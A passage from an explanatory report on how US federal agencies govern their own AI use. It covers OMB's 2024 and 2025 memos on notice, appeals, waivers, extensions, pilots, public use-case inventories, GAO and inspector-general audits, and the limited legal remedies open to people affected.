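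Neither memo specifies who should hear an appeal or prohibits that person from relying on the same AI output. A reviewer who starts by reading the original score may defer to it for the same reasons the first official did.

The 2024 memo also required agencies to give reasonable and timely notice to people who used a service that relied on covered AI and were likely to be affected by it. If rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision about someone, such as a denied benefit or a transaction marked as fraudulent, the agency had to notify them, provide a way to contact the agency and explain any right to appeal. The agency could delay this notice where necessary, for example during an active criminal investigation. The memo did not create a new right to a full explanation of the model, but a footnote suggested describing the data behind the decision and the general design of the system. The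 2025 memo contains none of these requirements.

An appeal is much harder to use if the agency doesn't disclose that AI was involved in the decision. Suppose a model matches benefit claimants to wage records and attributes one person's wages to a claimant with the same name. An official sees the extra income and stops the claimant's payments. Other laws may still entitle the claimant to a letter and an appeal, but the agency may explain only that the claimant earns too much. The claimant sends in payslips, but they conflict with the agency's records, and the reviewer trusts the records. If the agency had mentioned the matching model in its letter, the claimant could have asked which records the model had used, and the reviewer would have known to check the match.

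In other cases, the agency sends no letter. For example, a model may rank a job applicant low on a list or leave a patient out of a group that clinicians will contact. These people see no decision that they could appeal. The 2025 memo recognises that AI can create risks when the people affected do not know it influenced a decision, but it gives them no way to find out. The public inventory does not tell them either, because it lists systems but not the cases in which agencies used them.

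Agencies might reasonably fear that nobody would read notices about AI, particularly as it spreads into routine steps of every process. This concern applies more to notifying every user of a service than to notifying people who have just lost a benefit. Adding one sentence to a letter the agency already sends would take very little effort.

Notice also has limits because, as Green points out, review after the fact puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm and may lack the means or knowledge to challenge it. For many safety systems, such as those at a dam, an appeal is useless, and the fail-safe and the engineer have to prevent failures.

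### Opting out and giving feedback

Until 2025, agencies also had to give people a prominent and convenient way to opt out of rights-impacting AI in favor of a human alternative, where practicable. This requirement did not apply to AI used solely for fraud detection, cybersecurity or criminal investigations, and a Chief AI Officer could waive it if the human alternative would be less fair or the opt-out would cause undue hardship. The 2025 memo offers a choice only to people in pilot programs, and only "when possible".

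There is a stronger case for dropping the requirement to offer a human alternative than for dropping notice. Agencies need enough trained staff to provide the alternative, and their decisions may be slower or less consistent than the AI's. But an opt-out helps people for whom a system works badly for reasons the agency hasn't discovered, such as someone whose face an identity check repeatedly fails to recognise. Without an opt-out, they have to wait for the system to fail them and then appeal.

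The requirement to seek public feedback survives in a weaker form. Under the 2024 memo, agencies had to consult the communities affected by rights-impacting AI, and could do so through hearings, surveys, usability tests or meetings with federal employee groups and unions. An agency was not supposed to go ahead with a use if the feedback led it to conclude that the use would do more harm than good. Vought's version requires agencies to let users and the public submit feedback "where appropriate" and to use it to inform their decisions. It no longer suggests meeting with employee groups and unions, although the staff who work with a system every day are often the first to notice when it goes wrong.

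The new duty applies to all high-impact AI, including systems that affect only safety. Under the 2024 consultation practice, families living below the dam had no right to be consulted about its software. They may now get a web form, which they could use to report a wet patch on the embankment, for example. The form would be useful only if the agency has told them it exists and an engineer reads what they send.

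## Waivers, extensions, pilots and exempt agencies

An agency can lawfully use high-impact AI without following every minimum practice if its Chief AI Officer grants a waiver or certifies the project as a pilot. Under the 2024 memo, an agency could also ask OMB for more time. The practices do not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

### Waivers

The rules for waivers barely changed in 2025. A Chief AI Officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must consult other relevant officials and make a written finding based on a risk assessment of the specific system in its setting. No one else in the agency can make the decision, and OMB does not have to approve it.

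A waiver has no end date, but the officer must certify every year that it is still valid and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must send OMB its scope, the justification and the evidence. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as law and government policy allow. If it has no active waivers, it must say so publicly.

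At the dam, the first ground might apply to a test of the spillway model. The most realistic test would let the model work the gates during a real flood, which could drown people downstream, so the officer could waive that test and keep the other practices. The second ground is harder to judge. Suppose the only engineer who understands the leak-detection software helped to build it, and finding an independent reviewer would take three months. The officer could call the delay unacceptable, but the engineers can keep inspecting the dam on foot every week in the meantime, so the agency's critical work would continue. Neither memo defines "critical" or "unacceptable", so a less careful officer might grant the waiver anyway.

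Patel (2023) warned senators in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement for the Brennan Center for Justice, that the second ground would be too easy to meet. Patel also objected that the draft 2024 memo did not require agencies to report waivers publicly. Other commenters asked for time limits, periodic reviews or no waivers at all. In response, OMB added the yearly certification and the public summary, but it did not add a time limit or narrow the second ground. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024) listed the duty to publicise and justify each waiver among the policy's transparency measures.

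### Extensions

Under Young's 2024 memo, an agency could ask OMB for up to one more year if a particular use could not feasibly comply by December 1, 2024. The agency had to apply by October 15, justify the delay, describe how it was limiting the risks in the meantime and explain how it would eventually comply. OMB ruled out renewals. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) also required agencies to state in the inventory whether they had requested an extension for each covered use.

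OMB granted 206 extensions, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a web page of the federal Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council. Agencies most often wanted more time for the independent evaluation, the mitigation of emerging risks and the impact assessment. OMB considered their reasons and plans, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt a critical government process.

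Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases" (Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*), but the numbers do not fit that description. The council's page lists 206 extensions and 227 covered uses, which would mean that nine in ten had one. That total was incomplete, however, because the Justice Department had not yet published its inventory, as Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* reported. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, updated in January 2025, lists 351 covered uses, 124 of them at Justice. If that list includes every use with an extension, OMB granted extensions for about 59 percent of covered uses.

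The council did not break down the 206 extensions by agency, but other published figures imply that Justice and Veterans Affairs together received at least 153. Homeland Security received five, and the remaining agencies on OMB's list had only 48 covered uses between them, so they could have received at most 48 extensions.

Veterans Affairs had 145 covered uses, the most of any agency. A spokesperson told Nextgov that a large proportion of the department's AI consisted of medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (*VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI*, 2025). A cleared device can still lack the impact assessment that OMB required of the department. Switching it off for that reason could harm patients, so allowing extra time to complete the assessment would be sensible.

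Homeland Security named its five uses. Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*, a post by the department's Chief AI Officer, listed:

- a translation app for informal conversations between border officers and the public;
- two tools, Babel and Fivecast ONYX, that search social media and other public sources for information on people whom border officers are already investigating;
- a scanner that looks for weapons and other objects hidden on pedestrians at border facilities;
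- a tool that finds faces in video evidence, so that investigators can compare them with government databases.

The department needed the time mainly to get information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. It had therefore been using these products without some of the basic facts an impact assessment should contain.

Homeland Security's extensions ran until December 1, 2025, the latest date the 2024 memo allowed. By then the 2025 memo had moved the deadline to April 3, 2026 for everyone. A system with an extension could therefore run for 16 months past the original deadline without meeting every practice. The 2025 memo offers no extensions, so an agency that missed the new deadline had to get a waiver, find another exemption or stop using the AI.

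### Pilots

Vought's 2025 memo exempts pilots of proposed AI uses from the minimum practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

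Only the first two conditions are firm, because the others are qualified by "when possible" and "where practicable". The memo sets no maximum number of months or people for a pilot. Agencies do not have to send the certification to OMB or publish it. Even if a pilot appears in the inventory, the agency does not have to answer the risk-management questions for it.

The 2024 memo treated pilots as the final stage of testing and did not exempt them just for being pilots. An agency could skip the practices only while evaluating a product for purchase or carrying out the testing that the memo required. Under a footnote, the testing exception did not cover real-world use unless the memo specifically allowed it. Because a pilot was part of the testing, it was somewhat unclear how much an agency had to finish before starting one. The 2025 memo resolved this by exempting pilots.

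An exemption for pilots has a reasonable purpose. If ten employees want to try a tool for three weeks, a full impact assessment and independent review could take longer than the trial, and the agency would learn less about the tool from them than from using it.

But a small pilot can be as dangerous as full deployment for the people it affects. If the agency tests its leak-detection software at one dam for a month while engineers continue their weekly walks, the pilot adds information without removing any protection. If it cuts the walks during the pilot, the families downstream face the same danger as they would after a full launch. The option to leave the pilot doesn't help them, because they never interact with the software. OMB could have required agencies to keep existing safeguards in place during pilots.

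The word "proposed" should also limit the exemption, because an agency that relabelled a tool already in daily use as a pilot would have trouble showing that anything about it was still only proposed.

### Intelligence, defense and national security systems

The Intelligence Community is the group of agencies and offices that carry out federal intelligence work. Both memos encourage its members to follow the minimum practices but do not require them to. Some members, such as the Office of Intelligence and Analysis at Homeland Security, belong to civilian departments.

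Neither memo covers AI that is part of a national security system. This legal category includes classified systems and systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. The exemption depends on the system, not the agency, so a civilian department can use it too.

The Defense Department has a narrower exemption. The Advancing American AI Act excuses it from the inventory, but it must still follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI outside its intelligence agencies and national security systems, for example when it uses AI to screen applicants for civilian jobs.

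| | Must follow the minimum practices? | Must publish an inventory? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Defense Department, outside its intelligence agencies | Yes | No |
| Intelligence Community | No | No |
| AI in any agency's national security systems | No | No |

Under the 2024 memo, the Defense Department still had to publish yearly totals, including how many of its uses affected rights or safety and whether they complied. It was unclear when these totals would follow the first inventories published under that memo, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024). The 2025 memo's inventory provisions do not mention totals. The department must still publish summaries of its waivers where the law allows, so the public could in principle learn that it had waived a test for a system that no public inventory listed.

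Several commenters on the 2024 draft feared that an agency could exempt a policing or immigration system by giving it a trivial national security purpose. Others asked OMB to cover systems that serve both national security and ordinary purposes. OMB refused because Executive Order 14110 required it to leave national security systems out. It added that federal law limits which systems qualify and that agencies should not apply the national security label lightly. Trump later revoked the executive order, which ended that requirement, but the 2025 memo kept the exclusion.

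Exempt AI can also influence decisions outside the exempt office. Patel pointed out that the Office of Intelligence and Analysis monitors social media and sends its reports to tens of thousands of police officers, who may use them to set priorities and choose targets. The office was developing machine-learning tools to analyse Homeland Security's data for itself and other parts of the department. A police officer who acts on one of its reports may not know that AI contributed to it, or that the AI was exempt from OMB's testing requirements.

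In October 2024, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which set a separate policy for national security AI. Executive Order 14110 had called for the memorandum to include "specific AI assurance and risk-management practices". Its accompanying framework banned some uses and set minimum practices for other high-impact ones. Hysen wrote that Homeland Security would explain in April 2025 how it would meet the new requirements.

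The change of administration weakened the standing of this policy. Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not in itself revoke the memorandum, but OMB stopped directing agencies to it. In a footnote to its 2024 memo, OMB had told agencies to expect the memorandum. The matching footnote in the 2025 memo omits it and cites Defense Department and Director of National Intelligence policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Those policies apply to their own organisations, so the footnote gives little guidance to a civilian department with a national security system.

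### The few waivers on record

Agencies have hardly used waivers. Hysen granted none in 2024. The Veterans Affairs inspector general's office reported in its compliance plan that it had no high-impact uses, no waiver process and no plans to issue waivers (VA OIG (2025)). After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories and a few listed them as an option but never used them.

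The Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department wrote in the inventory field for independent review that its Chief AI Officer had waived the practice and told OMB. But the department had also classified the tool as not high-impact, and such tools do not need a waiver. It may have reclassified the tool after granting the waiver, or it may have followed the practices voluntarily and recorded the one it skipped.

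It is also unclear whether the memo covers Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory run by a contractor. The legal definition of "agency" excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors run for national defense research. But the memo does apply to AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf, which may be why the tool is in the inventory. Either way, the waived rule probably did not apply to this document search tool, although its waiver is the best known in the federal record.

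One explanation for the low number is that agencies did the work and had nothing to waive. Martorana said that by mid-December 2024 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Hysen reported that 24 of Homeland Security's 29 deployed covered uses already complied. In 2026, Veterans Affairs filled in all nine risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. Agencies also had two years to prepare, because most of the 2025 practices came from the 2024 memo.

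The other explanation is that agencies had easier alternatives, and the evidence for this is strong for 2024. OMB granted 206 extensions, and Hysen alone determined that 27 presumed uses did not meet the definitions. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* criticised Homeland Security for defining the impact of its systems narrowly, which reduces internal scrutiny. Extensions were no longer available in 2026, but agencies could still reclassify or withdraw a use. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage of development, and the State Department retired one that had been in a pilot. Retiring a tool that cannot comply is an intended result of the rules, so these cases do not all count against the agencies.

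Some agencies neither complied fully nor used a waiver, extension or other lawful exception. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring was still in development. If the tool was in operation and not a pilot, NASA needed a waiver to keep using it. An agency without a waiver may therefore have met the requirement or ignored it.

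So the low count is poor evidence that agencies complied. A few well-reasoned waivers would be more reassuring, because each would identify a practice the agency could not follow and the official who decided to proceed without it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that waivers may become more common as agencies refine their approach, and that they could show "how risk management implementation is really going".

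### The Chief AI Officer's two jobs

Commenters on the 2024 draft objected that Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion over waivers. The officers' other duties strengthen the objection. Under the 2024 memo, they had to remove barriers to responsible AI use and advocate for its benefits, both inside the agency and in public. Under the 2025 memo, agencies must appoint an officer to "champion" their AI goals. An officer who has promoted a new system within the agency may therefore also decide whether it can skip independent review.

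OMB answered the complaint about discretion with the yearly certification and the public summary, which let outsiders criticise a bad waiver but leave the decision with the same officer. A better argument for combining the jobs is that an officer who promotes AI hears about projects early, when a missing test is still easy to run, and also has to answer for a system that fails in public. A separate compliance official might learn of the same project only when it was ready to launch. Hysen's decisions show that an officer with both jobs can be strict. Hysen determined that the AI in border surveillance towers did not meet the definitions, but still ordered Customs and Border Protection to follow the minimum practices for it because of public interest in the towers.

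That restraint depended on one officer's judgment, however, and the next officer may not share it. Under both memos, the officer is supposed to coordinate with "other relevant officials," but neither memo gives those officials the power to refuse a waiver. OMB could require a second signature from the deputy secretary who chairs the AI governance board or, in agencies without a board, from the senior privacy official. With so few waivers, this would take very little time. OMB could also approve waivers itself, as it did extensions, but it granted extensions for more than half of all covered uses, so it might not block many waivers.

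## Public inventories and the bodies that check agencies

The inventory is the main public record of the AI that agencies use and of whether they follow the minimum practices. Agencies write their own entries, and OMB checks them against a list of required fields before publishing them together. Auditors, inspectors general and congressional committees can compare the entries with an agency's internal records, but auditors and inspectors general cannot order an agency to switch a system off.

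### How an agency reports its AI

For 2025, OMB let agencies report 20 kinds of common commercial AI as a group, by certifying to OMB and the public that they used them. These include AI for transcribing meetings, drafting documents, writing code, booking travel, managing cybersecurity and unlocking phones by face recognition. OMB considered it impracticable to report every off-the-shelf tool individually, but the law does not let agencies omit these tools. Some agencies report more than the minimum. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, includes estimated numbers of software licences for each category.

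An agency must still report a commercial tool individually if it classifies the tool's use as high-impact. For example, although cybersecurity is on the group list, Veterans Affairs individually reported a high-impact tool that detects unusual behaviour on its network and responds automatically.

An individual entry can have up to 32 fields. Twenty-three are general and cover matters such as the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its stage of development, the vendor, the data behind the model, and whether the system handles personal information. The other nine concern risk management, and agencies have to fill them in only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. The agency with the leak-detection software at the dam could answer them like this:

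| Question, in short | Possible answer | What a reader still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agency test the AI before deployment? | Yes | The software missed two of 20 leaks |
| Has it completed an impact assessment? | Yes | No data came from a major flood |
| What are the potential impacts, and how did the agency identify them? | A missed leak could breach the dam, according to its engineers | How likely that is |
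| Has there been an independent review? | Yes | The reviewer advised keeping the weekly walks for a flood season |
| Is there a process for ongoing monitoring? | Yes | How often staff repeat the tests |
| Do operators get sufficient training? | Yes | How many of the software's errors they notice |
| Is there an appropriate fail-safe? | Yes | Whether it has ever worked in a flood |
| Can affected people appeal? | Not applicable | How else residents could object |
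| How has the agency consulted users and the public? | Feedback from users | Whether anyone asked the families downstream |

Only the question about potential impacts requires an answer in the agency's own words. The rest are multiple choice, which makes entries easy to compare but lets an agency report a poor test and a good one in the same way. The answers are still useful to an auditor, who can ask an agency that answered "yes" to show the test.

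The form was longer under the Biden administration. According to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*, OMB dropped questions about notice, opting out and differences in performance between demographic groups. Those cuts roughly follow the changes in the 2025 memo. OMB also stopped asking whether a high-impact tool could act without human intervention. That cut is harder to explain, because the memo still requires human oversight and fail-safes. Readers of the new form may be unable to tell whether a model only recommends a spillway setting or also operates the gates.

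### What agencies can leave out

Agencies can leave national security systems and basic and applied research out of their inventories. They must still report a research project if it is meant to produce a particular application for the agency, already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or has an approved agreement to move into operation. They are supposed to include any other use they are unsure about.

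Agencies can also withhold a use, or some of its details, if publication would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. OMB does not allow agencies to withhold an entry merely because the public does not use the system, or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or an embarrassing mistake. An agency that waives a practice for a withheld use must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each.

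Some agencies keep a large part of their AI off the public list. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI uses in its internal inventory in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. AI Analytics counts only 24 withheld entries in the whole 2025 government-wide file, but it counts entries that agencies listed without details, so it probably misses uses that they removed entirely.

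### How OMB combines the lists

Agencies submit their inventories to OMB and post the public versions on their own websites as spreadsheets. OMB then combines the posted versions and publishes them on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. The original dates for 2025 were November 4 for submission and December 2 for publication. After a 43-day government shutdown, OMB moved them to December 22 and January 28, 2026. OMB promised the combined file "soon" on its GitHub page, *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, and released it in April.

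The combined file can go out of date quickly. According to Government Executive, OMB last updated it on April 14, but agencies may revise their own lists at any time and had to update them to reflect the April 3 deadline. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) includes a spreadsheet dated May 4 and an April 7 version in the machine-readable format that OMB requires. Anyone investigating a particular system should therefore start with the agency's own website and save a copy.

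As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory, though unpublished instructions may exist. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reported that OMB sent agencies the first version of the 2025 instructions in June 2025 without making it public. Earlier instructions had been public from the start, so outsiders knew in advance what agencies would have to disclose.

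### Reading the totals

Government Executive reported that the inventory grew 105 percent in 2025, while FedScoop reported nearly 70 percent. Both used a 2025 total of 3,611 uses but compared it with different totals for 2024.

Government Executive used a 2024 total of 1,757, which almost certainly comes from the first combined list, published by OMB in December 2024 before several agencies had reported. Late submissions had raised the total to 2,133 by January 23, 2025, with the Justice Department's 240 uses accounting for nearly two-thirds of the increase. The later total is the fairer baseline and gives a rise of 69 percent.

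Even that figure overstates the growth in AI use, because some agencies changed what they reported:

| Agency | Uses in 2024 | Uses in 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 18 | 425 | 407 |
| Energy | 79 | 340 | 261 |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 447 | 176 |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 | 138 |
| Justice | 240 | 314 | 74 |
| All agencies | 2,133 | 3,611 | 1,478 |

NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase, mostly because it began to list research projects. A spokesperson told FedScoop that no major change in the agency's strategy or use of AI had caused the rise. Without NASA, the government-wide total rose by 51 percent.

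How agencies count research has distorted the totals before. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that NASA and the Commerce Department reported the most AI uses of any agencies in fiscal year 2022, but two years later NASA listed only 18. The Energy Department's total jumped in 2023, when the department cited clearer rules on research, then fell in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. GAO counted about 1,200 current and planned uses across the government in the 2022 inventories, but the combined list for 2023 had only about 700, a drop surely too large to be explained by agencies abandoning AI uses.

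The total of 3,611 includes systems that are not in operation. AI Analytics counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses still in development or acquisition, and 314 retired ones. That leaves 338 entries without a recognisable stage. Agencies have to list a retired use for one more year, so shutting a system down does not lower the total immediately.

Entries also vary in how much AI they represent. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages as separate uses, sometimes more than once, while others did not list them at all. Some listed the same tool separately for several offices. By contrast, a chatbot with 10,000 users may appear only on the group list. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

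Sources disagree on how many agencies reported. Brookings and AI Analytics count 41, while Government Executive counts 56. The larger number may include agencies that submitted only a group list or a statement that they used no AI.

### Missing identifiers, blanks and lost detail

To follow a system from year to year, readers need an identifier that stays the same when the agency changes the system's name or description. Agencies must give each use an identifier when they report to OMB, but not all of them maintain these identifiers. OMB's instructions make tracking harder by letting agencies delete the identifier column from their public lists, which OMB uses to build the combined file.

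Without published identifiers, Brookings had to match entries by agency and name to find out which systems had lost a high-risk label in 2025. That method could have missed a system if the agency renamed it and removed its label in the same year, even if the agency had good reasons for both changes. OMB could fix this by requiring agencies to publish the identifiers, which reveal nothing sensitive on their own.

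Blank answers are a bigger problem. According to Brookings, more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked at least some of the required risk management information. AI Analytics found that agencies left each safeguard field blank for about 71 percent of the 445 high-impact uses. They reported an established appeals process for 16 uses, a process under development for 78, and no applicable process for 34.

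These figures do not show that agencies skipped the work. The second set includes pilots and systems in development, whose owners do not have to answer the risk questions. The Brookings figure covers only deployed systems, so it is better evidence of a failure to report, but it counts an entry with one missing answer the same as one with nine. OMB's file may also lack answers that agencies added later. Still, the public cannot use the inventory to confirm that agencies follow the practices if most of the relevant entries are incomplete.

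A completed field can be uninformative too. Friedler and Selbst compared the 2024 entries of two departments with many systems affecting rights or safety. Veterans Affairs described in detail the risks of REACH VET, its suicide prediction program. It said that clinicians might rely too heavily on the risk estimate, the model might be biased, and coroners might have recorded some causes of death incorrectly. The department also disclosed that the model's performance was getting worse and that it was working on an update.

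The Justice Department answered "None" to the question about key risks for every system in use that it had to assess. These systems included biometric tools and ShotSpotter, which uses AI to detect gunshots. A study the Justice Department funded raised concerns about such gunshot detectors. Unlike the other department's answers, the Justice Department's gave readers nothing they could use to judge a system.

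Veterans Affairs dropped much of this detail a year later. Friedler told FedScoop that the 2025 release no longer explained as fully how the department managed risks and protected veterans. The department might still be taking the same care, Friedler said, but the missing information gave "a lot less confidence" that it was. The new form does not fully explain the loss, because agencies can still describe potential impacts at length. Departments will need some encouragement to keep admitting problems such as a suicide model getting worse, because doing so invites criticism.

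### OMB as supervisor

Several bodies can check what agencies report, with different powers:

| Body | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | Sets the rules, collects the reports and helps to decide agencies' budgets | Its small technical office cannot inspect thousands of uses |
| GAO | Audits agencies for Congress and publishes its findings | Agencies can decline its recommendations |
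| Inspectors general | Examine records and interview staff inside their own agencies | They cannot order managers to change a system |
| Congress | Passes laws, controls spending and questions officials | It rarely looks at individual systems |
| Courts | Can overturn unlawful decisions | Someone with the right to sue must bring a case |

On paper, OMB has the strongest position to check agencies. It receives information that agencies withhold from the public, and it can ask for the evidence behind their decisions. It can also improve the inventory by sending incomplete entries back. Yet it published the 2025 file with required answers missing for most deployed high-impact uses.

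OMB is also responsible for promoting AI across the government, and it has been slow to meet some of its own obligations. In December 2023, GAO criticised it for not issuing the guidance Congress had ordered in 2020. By May 2024, OMB had issued a memo that met most of the requirement, but it still had not given agencies a template for their compliance plans. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO's March report on privacy, found gaps in OMB's government-wide guidance. GAO recommended that OMB tell agencies which known privacy risks their policies should address and help them share good practice, including how to audit models.

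### What GAO found

GAO can compare the published inventory with internal documents and ask officials about systems that seem to be missing, which a reader of the inventory cannot do. Its 2023 review covered 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had reported AI uses. Only five of the 20 had provided complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as omitting a use's stage of development, and two had listed systems they later decided were not AI.

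GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies but could not make them comply. Many were still open in the summer of 2024. Homeland Security had sent GAO its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO concluded that gaps remained.

The IRS audit examined a single agency in more depth. More than a quarter of the agency's inventory entries did not explain how the AI was supposed to benefit it. GAO also found that the inventory omitted several AI tools that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. An analysis of the published spreadsheet could not have found these tools because they had no entries. These omissions matter more than most because an error in a criminal case can deprive someone of their liberty.

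The audit suggests that the loss of staff is one reason such gaps persist. The IRS research group told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time during the staff cuts of 2025, and the agency had no plan to replace their skills. Meanwhile, the agency's internal inventory had grown from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, which included checking the quality of entries and clarifying for staff which uses they must report.

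GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. This would help with the testing problems described earlier, since an agency that has negotiated access to a vendor's model could show others how.

### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, has drawn more scrutiny over its AI reporting than most agencies. It published no AI inventories from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2024 Senator Joni Ernst asked the agency why it had not reported uses that its officials had discussed in public, including fraud detection in loan programs. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, about two months after the deadline, and listed seven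 uses, all in early development.

GAO reported on the SBA that May. SBA officials could not determine why earlier inventories had never appeared, and cited missing documentation and staff turnover. GAO (2026) also found that the agency had paused its use of AI, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects, while it revised its policies. The full report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), recommended that the SBA set up policies to ensure that it reports every year, and the agency agreed.

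The SBA's inspector general then found that the new inventory was incomplete. Inspectors general work inside agencies but are legally independent of the managers they examine. In an advisory published on September 28, 2026, the office reported that the SBA had no complete AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and that its AI governance board had never met (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

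The advisory highlighted a pilot, missing from the inventory, that looked for fraud in pandemic relief loans. The inspector general believed the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

The managers might be right about the classification if investigators examine each flagged loan independently, because the AI's output might then not be a principal basis for any decision. But fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes, so the SBA should have put its reasoning in writing. The classification also doesn't affect whether the SBA should have reported the pilot, because agencies must list pilots, including those exempt from the minimum practices, unless they have legal grounds to withhold them.

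The inspector general made six recommendations, four of them on policy and governance. The other two were that the SBA collect all its AI uses for the inventory at least once a year and improve how it identifies high-impact uses. The SBA accepted all six, and the inspector general will close each one when managers provide evidence that they have carried it out.

This case shows how useful an inspector general can be. The inspector general's staff knew of a system that was not in the inventory, could question its managers, and challenged a classification that outsiders would not have known about. The Veterans Affairs inspector general also found the gaps in the department's monitoring of clinical chat tools. But these reviews are occasional, so an agency can run a system for a long time before anyone examines it.

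Congress has responded to the SBA's failures with two narrow bills. H.R. 8664, as introduced in the House, would give the agency 45 days to send Congress a plan for disclosing its AI in line with the Advancing American AI Act and OMB's memo (U.S. Congress, 2026). H.R. 8881 would require a yearly report to Congress on the benefits and risks of the agency's AI. The House Small Business Committee approved the bill unanimously in May 2026, FedScoop reported.

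### Can anyone outside government sue?

People and organizations outside government cannot count on being able to sue an agency just for violating one of the memos. Both memos state that they create no enforceable rights, and the law requiring inventories does not give the public a specific right to sue over them.

People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a person harmed by a final agency action ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. Skipping a test or an independent review is normally only a step toward a final action. Courts can also order an agency to take an action it has failed to take, but the Supreme Court held in Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004) that they can order only specific actions the law requires. An internal memo that disclaims legal rights is a weak basis for such an order.

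A claimant could try invoking the principle that agencies must follow their own rules, which courts trace to the 1954 case Accardi v. Shaughnessy. Courts apply it most readily to formal regulations and to procedures meant to protect individuals. They are more reluctant to enforce instructions about internal management. The requirement to offer an appeal might be the strongest basis for such a claim, because it exists to protect the person affected, but the memo's disclaimer would count heavily against the claimant.

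People can still sue an agency over what it did to them. Someone who loses benefits because a model attributed another person's wages to them may have a claim under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, the benefits law or the Privacy Act. The agency's failure to test the model could then serve as evidence that it acted arbitrarily. But the claimant would first have to discover that AI was involved, and the 2025 memo no longer requires the agency to disclose that.

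The inventory has a firmer legal basis than the minimum practices because Congress ordered agencies to publish it. An advocacy group might persuade a court to make an agency release a missing inventory, but the group would have to show that the lack of information had harmed it. Groups can also request impact assessments under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency wrongly refuses. Neither kind of lawsuit would let a judge decide whether the agency had tested its AI well enough. For a safety system like the one at the dam, residents may have no claim until someone has been hurt.

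### Rules that their author can withdraw

Friedler and Selbst make the best case for relying on memos despite these limits. An agency head cannot tell from the principles in Executive Order 13960 whom to appoint or what to test, and OMB could not write separate rules for thousands of uses. A large government therefore needs intermediate instruments that are specific enough for agencies to follow and OMB to check, but general enough to fit every agency's work.

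The OMB memos also create a council where agencies can share templates and technical resources. Canada's questionnaire is another intermediate instrument, but departments there must publish their completed assessments, so outsiders and other departments can read them directly. Friedler and Selbst argue that any organisation which applies broad principles to very different kinds of work will need some such document, though they do not argue that either approach is better. They point to similar documents at Microsoft and GAO, and to a Maryland law that requires the state government to write one.

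OMB writes the rules, interprets them, supervises compliance and can withdraw them. In 2025, it announced in a single sentence that the new memo "rescinds and replaces" the old one. If OMB ignores a breach, no other body can enforce the memo directly. An agency that expects the rules to change may also put off an expensive test.

Friedler and Selbst accept much of this. They expect compliance to vary when OMB defers to agencies, and cite the contrast between Veterans Affairs and Justice. They think the memos will work only if each administration is willing to enforce its own rules and the public keeps up the pressure. They also suggest that the Biden memo may have left more oversight to later administrations than intended.

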